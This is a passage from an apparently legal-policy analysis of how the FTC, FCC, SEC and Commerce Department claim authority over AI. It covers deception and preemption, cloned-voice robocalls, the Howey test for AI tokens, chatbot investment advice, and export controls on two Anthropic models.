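The preemption claim depends on the deception claim, which critics attack first. The FTC's evidence about what consumers expect is thin. The agency asserts that consumers accept AI outputs without fact-checking them over 90 percent of the time. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026) traces this figure to a magazine article about a report by Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. The report found that 8.7 percent of users checked facts and claims that mattered. People who do not check may be busy or lazy, or may not care much about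 the answer, so the figure does not show whether they believe the developer put accuracy above everything else. A survey could test that belief, but the FTC did not cite one.

The marketing claims are similarly weak evidence. The FTC cites OpenAI's remark that it is "working hard" to make its systems more reliable, and the description of the chatbot Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". Courts usually treat such phrases as puffery, or boasts too vague to prove false.

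Szóka and colleagues also object on constitutional grounds. They argue that a chatbot's answers are its developer's speech, and that most are not commercial speech, the kind the FTC may police for deception. The FTC never enforced the 1922 *Encyclopedia Americana*'s promise to be free of "prejudice or bias of any kind". In 2004 its chairman declined to investigate the Fox News slogan "Fair and Balanced" because he saw no way to do so without evaluating the news itself. The Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that the government may not correct the mix of views on social media platforms merely because it considers the mix biased.

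The FTC's lawsuit against the publisher Agora Financial, over advertisements for a diabetes book, shows what the agency can do within these limits. In 2020, a federal court in Maryland declined to assess whether the book's medical theories had enough scientific support, but it found two misrepresentations that anybody could check. The advertisements promised that the method had "nothing to do with changing your diet", although part of the method was about diet, and they called it "scientifically proven", although nobody had tested it.

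The International Center for Law & Economics, a research center that studies regulation through economics, agrees that the FTC can pursue concrete false claims in marketing. But it doubts that reasonable users expect perfect accuracy, since OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others all warn that their systems make mistakes. This objection is weaker than it looks, because warning users that a model may make accidental mistakes does not tell them that its maker has deliberately made it less accurate.

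The FTC could best answer its critics by narrowing its theory to cases where it can show that a company advertised one design and built another. It would then not have to decide what is true about history or politics. For example, a company might sell a loan-scoring model as its most accurate predictor of default, while its own records show that it trained the model to depart from its best estimates. The FTC could compare the advertisement with the records, and both with how many borrowers repaid. Sayyed (2026), in another comment on the proposal, accepts that AI products have no exemption from Section 5 and cites cases the FTC has already brought against companies such as Evolv and Workado over claims about AI performance.

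The FTC's deception theory is weakest for chatbot answers about history, the example the FTC chose. It works best for models that score and rank people, which are also Colorado's main concern. This gives the FTC a better case on deception than its critics allow, but the claim about preemption still fails.

### Can a company obey both laws?

Courts recognize two forms of conflict preemption. In the first, a company cannot obey both federal and state law. ICLE gives the example of *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), in which patients argued that state law required makers of generic drugs to put stronger warnings on their labels. The state claims failed because federal law did not let those makers change the labels on their own.

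Suppose the company behind Pip sells a version that ranks job applicants for employers in Colorado. The company discovers that Pip ranks people lower for gaps in their employment, which hurts many mothers, so it removes that factor. If the gaps never predicted job performance, Pip is now more accurate and the FTC has no reason to object. If they did, Pip is less accurate, but the company can put a notice on the results page: "This ranking ignores gaps in employment, to reduce the risk of discrimination." The company has then dealt with the discrimination without misleading the employer.

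Disclosure therefore seems to satisfy both laws, and Steptoe describes it as a way to comply with both. If a notice prevents the deception, it is possible to obey both laws, and the argument from impossibility fails by the FTC's own reasoning. ICLE knows of no state AI law that makes it impossible to comply with Section 5.

The FTC could answer that adequate disclosure is hard to achieve. Arnold & Porter explain that a notice would have to be prominent and persistent enough to change what people expect, and that a line in the terms of service would not be enough. The relevant people may include those on whom a company uses the system, such as its employees, as well as its customers. It is also unclear whether a general statement that outputs comply with anti-discrimination law would suffice. A developer whose model passes through several other firms would have trouble making sure that a notice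 reaches the people who need to see it.

But the FTC sets the standard that creates these practical difficulties, and setting it too high would also raise First Amendment problems. The Supreme Court has let governments require "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures about products, but political bias in AI is controversial, and Szóka and colleagues object to any rule that makes companies disparage their own models. The notice about employment gaps is factual and probably safe. A required notice that Pip is "not designed to give the best answer possible" would be much more doubtful, because the company may believe that its adjusted ranking is the better answer.

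### Does state law obstruct a federal purpose?

In the second form of conflict preemption, a company can obey both laws, but the state law stands in the way of what Congress was trying to achieve. This form suits the FTC better. Arnold & Porter suggests the agency could argue that Congress wanted to protect consumers from deception, and that a law like Colorado's makes hidden distortion more likely because it pushes developers to alter outputs in ways that are difficult to disclose fully.

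One problem with this argument is that almost any legal duty gives somebody a reason to hide something. State taxes tempt companies to conceal income, yet nobody thinks securities law, which punishes such concealment, preempts those taxes. Courts have also become wary of broad appeals to a statute's purpose. ICLE quotes an opinion by Justice Gorsuch that judges must look for a preemptive purpose in the "text and structure" of the statute, and the FTC has not pointed to anything in the text of Section 5 that shows one.

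The history of the FTC Act also weakens the agency's argument for preemption. For decades, states have enforced their own laws on deceptive business practices alongside the Act, and many of those laws are modeled on it. Courts generally presume that Congress does not mean to displace state law in fields that states traditionally regulate. The FTC relies on *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline* (1988), in which federal law displaced a Michigan law on natural gas companies. But that decision rested on a comprehensive federal scheme for regulating the gas industry, whereas Section 5 is one general prohibition. A binding FTC rule on AI disclosures would give the agency a stronger argument, because a valid federal regulation can preempt a conflicting state law and a policy statement cannot.

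The privacy group EPIC goes further in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), arguing that following Colorado's rules cannot mislead anyone because a reasonable consumer expects companies to obey the law, including state civil rights law. It adds that a biased AI system may itself be an unfair practice. In 2023 the FTC brought a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over a facial recognition system that, according to the FTC, caused substantial injury to consumers, "especially to Black, Asian, Latino, and women consumers". The FTC also alleged that Rite Aid had failed to test how accurate the matches were.

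The Rite Aid case is awkward for the FTC because making the system more accurate would also have made it fairer. The system misidentified some groups more often than others, so a state law requiring bias testing would have served the FTC's purpose. Accuracy and fairness can conflict in other cases, as with the employment gaps, but a federal agency can hardly assume that they conflict in general.

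EPIC overstates its case in one respect. Most people may expect Pip's maker to obey Colorado law without knowing that this changes the ranking they paid for. If the company told them it had made no such change, it would be lying. ICLE suggests that the FTC may have meant only that complying with state law is no defense to a deception charge. That narrower claim is sound, and it leaves Colorado's law in force.

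A company that stopped following Colorado's law because of the FTC's statement would take a considerable risk. Colorado could sue, and the company would have to persuade a judge that Section 5 preempts the state law. Under *Loper Bright*, the judge would not have to defer to the FTC on that point.

### The FCC and artificial voices

The FCC's first claim of jurisdiction over AI was modest. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has agreed to them. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. The next month, the FCC ruled unanimously that an AI-generated voice is "artificial" under the 1991 law.

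The ruling was an ordinary use of an old statute. Congress had given the FCC authority over these calls, a cloned voice is "artificial" in the everyday sense of the word, and the ruling applied to callers the law already covered. It did not make the FCC a regulator of voice-cloning software. A company that uses the same software to narrate an audiobook is outside the 1991 law because it isn't making calls.

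### A disclosure standard for models

A reporting and disclosure standard for AI models would require a different kind of authority. The FCC mainly has authority over communication by wire and radio and over the companies that provide it, especially common carriers. Training a model is not communication in that sense, and its developer is neither a carrier nor, in most cases, a caller. The FCC once tried a smaller extension of its authority, by requiring television manufacturers to build in protection against copying. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected the requirement in 2005, holding that the FCC could not regulate what a television set did with a broadcast after receiving it. An AI model that answers a question on a company's server is at least as far removed from the transmission of a message.

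The FCC has looked to Section 253 of the Communications Act for authority over state AI laws. That section forbids state laws that prohibit anyone from providing telecommunications services and lets the FCC preempt them. In September 2025, before the President's order, the FCC began an inquiry into obstacles to building wired networks. According to Digital Policy Alert, it also asked whether state or local AI laws might prohibit telecommunications services. PYMNTS reported that industry groups urged the FCC to read Section 253 broadly.

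Twenty-three attorneys general replied that the FCC had no such authority. They gave examples of state AI laws, including rules on setting rents and on consumer scams, and said none was "remotely related to limiting the entry or operation of telecommunications networks" (quoted in Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption*). They are right about those laws. Section 253 might let the FCC override a state law that banned telephone companies from using AI to route traffic, because a company might then be unable to run its network, but it gives the FCC little basis for overriding a law about job applicants.

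The FCC's network inquiry is separate from the disclosure standard that the President asked for. *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says* (Roy, 2025) reported that the agency's chairman, Brendan Carr, said the day after the order that the FCC would start a proceeding on the standard. The order's deadline for starting it depended on when the Commerce Department published its list of state laws. By January 2026 the FCC had collected comments on the inquiry but had not proposed a standard for models. Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* reported that Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, had already threatened to sue over the order.

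Two court decisions from 2025 make the FCC's task harder. In January the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the FCC's net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic alike. Applying *Loper Bright*, the court decided for itself that broadband is an "information service" rather than a telecommunications service, so the FCC could not regulate its providers as common carriers. An online chatbot fits the statute's definition of an information service even better than broadband does, because the definition covers a capability for "generating, acquiring, storing, transforming, processing" and otherwise handling information via telecommunications.

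An agency that lacks the power to regulate something generally cannot preempt state laws on it. In 2019, in an earlier round of the net neutrality dispute, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that the FCC could not impose a blanket ban on state net neutrality laws after giving up its own authority over the subject.

In June 2025 the Supreme Court held 6–3, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, that federal trial courts do not have to follow the FCC's reading of the 1991 law when they decide private lawsuits. The case concerned whether the law's restrictions on junk faxes covered online fax services, but the holding also lets a trial judge decide afresh whether a cloned voice is "artificial". The 2024 ruling would probably survive because it follows the natural reading of that word, whereas a disclosure standard based on Section 253 would not have that support.

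### Who decides what an agency believes

Congress designed the FTC to have some independence from the President. At most three of its five commissioners may belong to the same party, and by statute the President could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld that protection in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935).

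The Court overruled that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026, two days before the FTC published its proposal. The case arose after President Trump dismissed FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter. As the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains, Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, so officials who use it on his behalf must answer to him, and he must be able to remove them at will. The FTC uses executive power when it issues binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues in federal court.

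The ruling directly covers only the FTC, but its reasoning probably applies to most commissions that do similar work. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Justice Sotomayor, in dissent, listed the FCC and the SEC among the agencies whose structure the ruling would upset. The change may be smaller for the FCC, since the Communications Act never expressly protected its members from removal. The Court treated the Federal Reserve as a special case and upheld its governors' protection from removal the same day.

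An earlier order, Executive Order 14215 of February 2025, makes the President's and the Attorney General's interpretations of law binding on the whole executive branch, including these commissions. Before *Slaughter*, a commissioner who disagreed could argue that the statute protected her job. Now the President can dismiss a commissioner who thinks that Section 5 does not preempt Colorado's law. The FTC will therefore tend to claim the jurisdiction that the President thinks it has. The FTC had only two commissioners when it voted on the proposal, both Republicans, and neither wrote a dissent.

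*Slaughter* does not change what the statutes mean. The President can decide which reading the FTC will defend, but judges decide whether that reading is correct, and they may give it less weight because of how the FTC arrived at it. When the President told the FTC to explain when its statute preempts certain state laws, he assumed that it preempts some of them. But the FTC improved its position by inviting public comments, as TechFreedom had urged. In 2010 a federal appeals court deferred to FTC interpretations partly because the agency had voluntarily taken comments on them.

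Later Presidents will have the same power. A President who shared EPIC's view could direct the FTC to withdraw the statement and treat biased AI systems as unfair under Section 5, as the agency did with Rite Aid. That President could also remove any commissioner who refused.

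## Tokens and investment advice: the Howey test and the securities regulators

Apart from its authority over companies with publicly traded shares, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can act on an AI company if the company raises money by selling something that the law treats as a security, or if its software gives paid advice about securities. In each case the SEC has to fit the technology into a definition that Congress wrote decades ago, in 1933 for securities and in 1940 for investment advisers.

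Some start-ups raise money by selling tokens, which are digital units that people can own and trade on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Whether a token sale is a securities sale depends on the Howey test, which the Supreme Court devised in a case about the sale of orange groves.

### The orange groves

In the early 1940s the W. J. Howey Company planted about 500 acres of citrus trees a year in Lake County, Florida. It kept half and offered the other half to the public to finance more planting. Justice Murphy described the sales in *Securities & Exchange Commission v. W. J. Howey Co.* (1946). Most buyers took an acre or two, in unfenced strips with 48 trees to the acre. A sister company offered to tend the trees and sell the fruit under a contract, usually for ten years, that the buyer could not cancel. Many buyers were guests at Howey's nearby hotel, where anyone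 who showed interest in the groves got a sales talk.

The SEC sued because Howey had not registered the offering, which would have meant disclosing facts about the business to the SEC and to buyers. Two lower courts ruled for Howey because they saw an ordinary land sale and a separate farming contract. The Securities Act's definition of a security includes stocks, bonds and any "investment contract", a term the act does not define. Murphy defined it as a scheme in which a person invests money in a common enterprise and expects profits from the efforts of the promoter or somebody else. He held that Howey's offer fitted this definition.

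The buyers had invested money by paying for their plots. Murphy found a common enterprise because plots that small made sense only as parts of a larger farm. The companies pooled the fruit and gave each buyer a share of the net profits, with no right to the oranges from particular trees.

Buyers expected profits because the sellers cited a return of 20 percent for one season and forecast 10 percent a year over ten years. People who buy something to use it are in a different position. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that "stock" in a New York housing cooperative was not a security, because people had bought it to get an apartment.

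The profits also had to come from other people's efforts. Most of Howey's buyers lived outside Florida and knew little about growing citrus, and they could not enter their own plots to market the crop without the company's consent. Murphy wrote that profits must come "solely" from others' efforts, but later courts relaxed this and ask whether the promoter's "essential managerial efforts" determine whether the enterprise succeeds.

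Justice Frankfurter, the only dissenter, would have accepted the lower courts' view of the facts. Every buyer had inspected the land, and nine of the 51 had not hired the service company. Murphy answered that the Securities Act covers offers as well as sales, so it was enough that Howey had offered the land and the service contract together.

### Why labels do not decide the matter

Murphy looked at the whole arrangement instead of the names on the documents. State courts had read "investment contract" this way before Congress borrowed the term. Congress also wanted people who raise money from the public to disclose what they are doing with it, and if labels were decisive, a promoter could avoid disclosure by selling a business as strips of land. In a later case quoted in the Justice Department's *SEC v. Edwards*, the Supreme Court said that Congress meant to regulate investments "by whatever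 name they are called". Lower courts have applied the test to beavers, chinchillas and warehouse receipts for Scotch whisky.

The answer also determines which of two federal agencies has authority. If a sale is a securities transaction, the SEC can require the seller to register it and can regulate the exchanges where people trade. If the thing on sale is only a commodity, authority belongs to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and similar contracts and can punish fraud and manipulation in the ordinary cash market. The CFTC generally cannot license cash exchanges or make sellers disclose anything, so a token outside the SEC's jurisdiction is free of most federal supervision until something goes wrong.

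### From The DAO to Ripple

The SEC first set out how the test applies to tokens in a July 2017 report on The DAO, an organization that existed mainly as software on the Ethereum blockchain. In 2016 The DAO sold about 1.15 billion tokens for ether (Ethereum's currency) then worth about $150 million. Its founders planned to invest the ether in projects and share the returns with token holders. Before The DAO had funded any project, an attacker took about a third of the ether.

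The SEC decided that paying in ether was an investment of money. Whether the token holders relied on the efforts of others was harder to decide, because they could vote on projects. The SEC found that the votes gave them little control. The founders had chosen "curators" who decided which proposals could reach a vote, and thousands of scattered, pseudonymous holders could not easily organize. The SEC did not bring a case, but it warned other sellers that securities law could apply to them.

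Over the next few years the SEC applied the test mostly by suing companies. One of them was Ripple Labs, which had sold its token, XRP, for years without registering the sales. In July 2023 Judge Analisa Torres, of the federal trial court in Manhattan, ruled that some of the sales met the test and others did not.

Ripple had sold about $729 million of XRP to hedge funds and other institutions under written contracts. Torres held that these were investment contracts, because the buyers knew they were paying Ripple and had heard how it planned to create demand for XRP. Ripple had sold about $757 million more on crypto exchanges. Trades there were anonymous and Ripple's sales were less than 1 percent of all trading in XRP, so buyers could not tell whether their money went to Ripple or to another seller. Torres held that these sales were not investment contracts, because the buyers could not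 reasonably expect Ripple to use their money to raise the price.

Torres's ruling protected professional investors and left out the general public, who usually need disclosure more. Less than three weeks later, Judge Jed Rakoff of the same court rejected her distinction in a case against Terraform Labs, whose tokens had lost about $40 billion in 2022. Rakoff reasoned that the Howey test does not distinguish buyers by how they bought, and that Terraform had made its promises to everyone. His reading seems closer to *Howey*. A hotel guest who had heard the company's forecasts would have relied on them just as much if he had bought his trees through an anonymous broker. But Torres was right that a buyer needs some reason to connect the purchase with the promoter's work.

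Ripple and the SEC dropped their appeals in August 2025, so no appeals court resolved the disagreement in Ripple's case. A $125 million penalty for the sales to institutions remained in place.

### The interpretation of March 2026

On 17 March 2026 the SEC published its own reading of the law in *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets*. The CFTC joined to say that it would administer its own statute consistently with that reading. The SEC sorts tokens into five categories but accepts that some will fit none of them or more than one.

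| Category | What it is | Example | Is the token itself a security? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital commodity | A token whose value comes from a working blockchain system and from supply and demand | Bitcoin, ether, XRP | No |
| Digital collectible | Something to collect or enjoy, such as digital art or a token inspired by an internet joke | CryptoPunks | No |
| Digital tool | A ticket, membership, credential or similar | An Ethereum domain name | No |
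| Stablecoin | A token designed to hold a steady value, usually against the dollar | A dollar token for making payments | Sometimes; a 2025 law excludes payment stablecoins from permitted issuers |
| Digital security | A share, bond or other security in token form | A company's shares recorded on a blockchain | Yes |

A token in one of the first three categories is not itself a security, but it can still be sold under an investment contract, as Howey's orange trees were. According to the SEC, a token becomes subject to such a contract when its issuer persuades people to invest by promising essential managerial work from which they can reasonably expect to profit. The contract is then the security. The SEC also conceded that courts require a common enterprise, which it had doubted in a 2004 decision.

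Much therefore depends on the issuer's promises, just as the FDA looks at a maker's claims when it judges a product's intended use. The SEC counts promises by the issuer or people it has authorized, including those on the issuer's website, in its official social media posts or in a white paper (a document describing the project). It does not count claims by unconnected fans. A promise must reach buyers by the time they buy, so a later promise does not turn an earlier sale into a securities sale.

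A detailed plan with milestones, named staff, funding and an explanation of how token holders will profit probably creates a reasonable expectation of profit, but vague promises without a workable plan probably do not.

The interpretation is weakest in its treatment of vague promises. It may require a promoter with a careful plan to register but not one who offers only excitement, although buyers need disclosure from the second promoter at least as much. Without an investment contract, the securities laws' ban on fraud generally does not cover the sale either. The SEC could reply that a reasonable person does not rely on empty boasts. The FTC could still pursue a boast that deceived consumers, but buyers would not get the disclosures that securities law requires.

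### How the contract ends

An investment contract ends when buyers can no longer reasonably expect the issuer to do the managerial work it promised. An issuer can end the contract by finishing that work. The SEC would judge whether the work is finished by the issuer's own description of it, so an issuer that promised to make its network "decentralized" would have to meet its own definition of that word.

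The investment contract can also end if the project fails, either because the issuer announces widely and unambiguously that it is abandoning the project or because it does nothing for so long that investors stop expecting anything from it. The issuer can still be liable for misleading investors along the way, and finishing the work later does not excuse an issuer that failed to register the original sale when it should have.

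An investment contract can stay attached to a token as it passes from one owner to the next, until the contract ends. During that time, sales on an exchange are securities transactions if buyers would reasonably still connect the token with the issuer's promises. Under the SEC's approach, a promise on the issuer's website could matter even if the seller is a stranger. This is closer to Rakoff's view than to that of Torres, who asked whether exchange buyers could know that they were paying Ripple.

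### What the SEC reversed

The interpretation supersedes a 2019 framework by SEC staff that listed dozens of relevant characteristics, such as whether a promoter kept a stake in the token or remained central to the network. The new approach gives much more weight to what the issuer told buyers.

The SEC now names 18 tokens as digital commodities, but several of these classifications are hard to reconcile with its earlier cases. In 2023 it sued the exchanges Coinbase and Binance and described Solana and Cardano, among other tokens, as "crypto asset securities". The Binance complaint also named Algorand. All three are among the 18. The list also includes LBRY Credits, although a federal court in New Hampshire ruled in 2022 that the issuer, LBRY, had sold the token as an unregistered security.

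The SEC's new approach only partly contradicts its earlier cases. The LBRY case concerned how the company had sold its token, and the SEC can still say that those sales were investment contracts. In the Binance case, the SEC had already said in 2024 that it did not mean the tokens themselves were securities, and it expressed regret for any confusion. But the cases against the exchanges concerned trading long after the first sales. Under its new approach, the SEC would have to show that the issuers' promises were still connected to the tokens when customers traded them. It dropped both cases in 2025.

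Proskauer's *SEC Releases Commission Interpretation on Application of Securities Laws to Digital Assets* explains that the SEC could act quickly because it issued an interpretive release instead of a binding rule. But Venable's *New Paradigm for Crypto Assets* (2026) notes that the release does not necessarily bind courts. Private investors can sue under the Securities Act, and because judges need not defer to the SEC since *Loper Bright*, a court could find an investment contract even if the SEC does not.

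Venable also notes that the release does not settle how state securities laws treat tokens. A token seller could satisfy the SEC and still face action from a state regulator. Oregon's attorney general sued Coinbase in April 2025, two months after the SEC had dropped its own case.

### The memorandum and the stalled bill

The SEC and the CFTC announced a memorandum of understanding on 11 March 2026, six days before the interpretation. According to Proskauer, they want to end a "turf war mentality", reduce duplicate regulation and coordinate their interpretations, procedures and data. Like the agreement between the FDA and the FTC, the memorandum cannot transfer legal power, so it does not authorize the CFTC to license cash exchanges for tokens.

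Congress could grant that power but has not. The House passed the CLARITY Act in July 2025. According to Amendment's summary, *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025*, the bill would create registration rules for exchanges, brokers and dealers in digital commodities, and would let a token move from the SEC's jurisdiction to the CFTC's once its blockchain system qualified as "mature".

On 15 September 2026 a motion to begin considering the bill failed in the Senate by 49 votes to 50, as EconoTimes reported in *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback* (2026). The motion needed 60 votes. By 1 December two House Democrats were raising the possibility of a new version in 2027, as EconoTimes reported in *Horsford, Gottheimer Point to Possible New CLARITY Act Version in 2027* (2026).

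The SEC has proposed binding rules under its existing powers. Croke Fairchild's *SEC Proposes "Regulation Crypto Assets"* (2026) describes two exemptions from registration, one for start-ups raising up to $5 million over four years and one for offerings of up to $75 million a year. An issuer could also file a form certifying that it had completed its promised work or permanently stopped it.

The SEC could challenge that certification, according to *SEC Proposes Tailored Exemptions for Cryptoasset Offerings* (2026). States would lose much of their power to require registration but could still pursue fraud. If the SEC adopts these rules, a later commission will have a harder time undoing them than the March interpretation, because repealing a legislative rule generally requires another round of notice and comment.

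### A token that pays for an AI model

None of the 18 tokens the SEC named was created to finance an AI model, so a company selling a token for that purpose would have to apply the general test to its own promises. Suppose a start-up wants to train a language model and run it on a network of rented computers. In March 2027 it raises $20 million by selling 100 million tokens at 20 cents each.

Customers will need the tokens to pay for computing on the network. In its white paper, the start-up names its engineers, sets out a budget and promises a finished model in 2028 and an open network in 2029. It also predicts that demand for computing will raise the token's price to a dollar. A teacher buys 10,000 tokens for $2,000.

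By 2031 the start-up has met every milestone, released the model and its code, and announced that its work is finished. About 3,000 independent operators run the network, and the start-up cannot change the software without their agreement. The teacher sells her tokens on an exchange for 60 cents each, or $6,000 in all, to a man she never meets.

| Element | The first sale, 2027 | The resale, 2031 |
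|---|---|---|
| Investment of money | Yes: the teacher pays $2,000 | Yes: the new buyer pays $6,000 |
| Common enterprise | Yes: the start-up pools $20 million in one project, and all holders gain or lose together | Doubtful: the money goes to the teacher, and nobody pools it |
| Expectation of profits | Yes: the white paper predicts that the price will rise fivefold | Possibly: the buyer may hope for a higher price or may want computing |
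| Efforts of others | Yes: there is no network until the start-up builds one | Probably not: the start-up has finished, and nobody else has promised essential managerial work |

The 2027 sale is an investment contract, even if the start-up calls its tokens "compute credits". The start-up advertised a profit, and there was no network to use yet, which weakens any claim by a researcher that she bought her tokens to use. The start-up would have to register the offering or find an exemption. The proposed $75 million exemption would be large enough, but the $5 million one would not.

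By 2031 the contract has probably ended. The token looks like a digital commodity, and the CFTC could act if somebody manipulated its price. If the start-up should have registered in 2027 and did not, it still broke the law, although investors may have run out of time to sue.

An AI company may find it harder to end an investment contract than the founders of a payment network would, because models go out of date quickly. Suppose customers use the network only because the start-up keeps its promise to release a better model every year. Token buyers in 2031 would then still depend on the start-up's efforts, and the tokens would remain subject to an investment contract no matter how many operators ran the computers. The start-up could end the contract more easily if it had promised only a network on which anyone could run any model.

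None of this gives the SEC authority over the model's behavior. It could punish the start-up for hiding a failed safety test if the failure would matter to investors, but it could not order the start-up to make the model safer.

### A chatbot that picks shares

Investment advice falls under a different statute, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. It defines an adviser as a person in the business of advising others, for compensation, on the value of securities or on whether to buy or sell them. An adviser owes its clients duties of care and loyalty and usually has to register with the SEC or a state. A "person" can be a company, so the company behind a chatbot could be an adviser.

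Suppose the general version of Pip costs $20 a month, and it names three shares when a subscriber asks which to buy. Those recommendations are advice about securities. SEC staff said in 1987 that almost any economic benefit counts as compensation, so the subscription probably qualifies even though it also pays for recipes and letters.

Under the same staff guidance, a firm is in the business of giving investment advice if it gives specific advice about securities on more than rare and isolated occasions. If Pip has a million conversations a day and recommends a share in one out of 500, it makes 2,000 recommendations a day, which would weaken any argument by the company that it is not in that business.

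The company might instead rely on the act's exclusion for publishers of a genuine newspaper or financial publication "of general and regular circulation". The Supreme Court interpreted those words in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). The SEC had revoked the registration of Christopher Lowe's investment advice business after courts convicted him of offenses that included misappropriating a client's money. He kept selling newsletters with stock tips to thousands of subscribers, and the SEC sued to stop him.

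Justice Stevens wrote for the majority that the newsletters fell within the exclusion. He concluded that Congress had wanted to regulate personal advice and leave the press alone. A publication qualifies if it offers impersonal advice to the general public, contains disinterested commentary instead of promotion, and appears regularly instead of being timed to exploit market events. Lowe's convictions did not change this, because nobody had shown that the newsletters themselves were dishonest. Three other justices thought Lowe was an adviser, but that the First Amendment did not allow the government to ban him from publishing.

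If Pip sends every subscriber the same list of ten shares each Monday, the list is a newsletter and *Lowe* probably protects it. If a subscriber tells Pip that she is 61, has $80,000 in savings and plans to retire in four years, and Pip asks how much she could afford to lose, then recommends five shares and an amount to put into each, the advice is personal and the exclusion probably does not apply. A notice that Pip does not give financial advice would be hard to reconcile with these recommendations.

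The company would have a weak case if it argued that software does not form a relationship with anyone. The subscriber may rely on Pip as she would on a human adviser, and the SEC already regulates companies whose automated services choose portfolios for clients. The First Amendment would not help the company much either, because the three justices who relied on it in *Lowe* accepted that the government may license people who exercise judgment on behalf of a particular client.

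The hardest case lies between the newsletter and the retirement plan. If a user asks Pip for three undervalued companies without revealing anything about herself, the answer is impersonal, but Pip writes it on request and does not circulate it regularly. *Lowe* does not settle which fact matters more. A court might well side with the company, since Stevens was mainly concerned with whether advice was personal.

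The SEC has had an easier time with firms already registered as advisers, because it has not had to establish that they are advisers. In March 2024 two such firms, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a total of $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI.

A broader SEC proposal from July 2023 also started from existing categories of business and would have applied to brokers and advisers that used technology to predict or guide investors' behavior. A firm would have had to eliminate or neutralize any conflict in which the technology put the firm's interests first, as when an app encouraged customers to trade more often because the firm earned money from each trade. Critics said the definition of technology was broad enough to include a spreadsheet.

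The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, after a change of administration. The rule would have applied to the company behind Pip only if that company was already a broker or an adviser under existing law.

### Howey as a model for AI law

Murphy called his definition "a flexible rather than a static principle", and the SEC applied it to The DAO 71 years later without asking Congress for a new law. A company cannot easily design around the test the way it might design around a limit on computing power, because the test concerns what investors are offered and what they can expect in return.

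The Howey test has also survived a challenge under the major questions doctrine. In 2024 the judge in the Coinbase case rejected the company's argument that the SEC needed clearer authorization from Congress to regulate crypto. She did not think the industry was important enough to the economy to trigger the doctrine, or that the SEC was claiming a new kind of power. An agency that tried to regulate the whole AI industry under an old, flexible definition could not count on a court finding that AI was also too unimportant to the economy.

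The flexibility of the Howey test has created uncertainty. In the almost nine years between the DAO report and the March 2026 interpretation, two judges in the same courthouse disagreed about sales on exchanges, and the SEC sued over tokens that it now calls commodities. The outcome depends on all the circumstances of a sale, so a company may not learn its legal position until a court has ruled. A new administration can also change how the SEC applies the test without changing the statute, and companies that closed under the stricter approach do not recover their losses.

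The Howey test explains only part of this uncertainty. The Supreme Court's definition stayed much the same while the SEC's enforcement priorities changed, and an agency can stop enforcing even a very precise law. A detailed token statute passed in 2017 might have brought more certainty, but it would probably have missed many products that companies invented later.

A test as flexible as Howey would be harder to use in a law on AI safety. Sellers of investment contracts must give investors the facts they need, and this main duty is similar for orange groves and tokens. AI products need more varied safeguards, and their makers could not tell from one broad test which ones to adopt. A broad test would work better with a general duty on AI developers to publish test results or report serious incidents, since they could comply without knowing every use of their models in advance.

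## The Commerce Department and Anthropic's models: is access an export?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to two of Anthropic's AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Export law covers things that leave the United States and some information that foreign persons receive inside the country. But when someone in Toronto uses a model on an American server, the model stays in the United States. Commerce's jurisdiction therefore depended largely on whether letting a foreign person use a model counts as exporting it.

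### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems.

On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company would need a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

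The letter left Americans free to use the models. But the requirement took effect at once and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) noted that the order also covered the company's foreign employees. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

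Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes a second letter that removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees. The list included roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic's foreign staff could also use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 stayed under the original restriction.

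On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

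### The dispute over the danger

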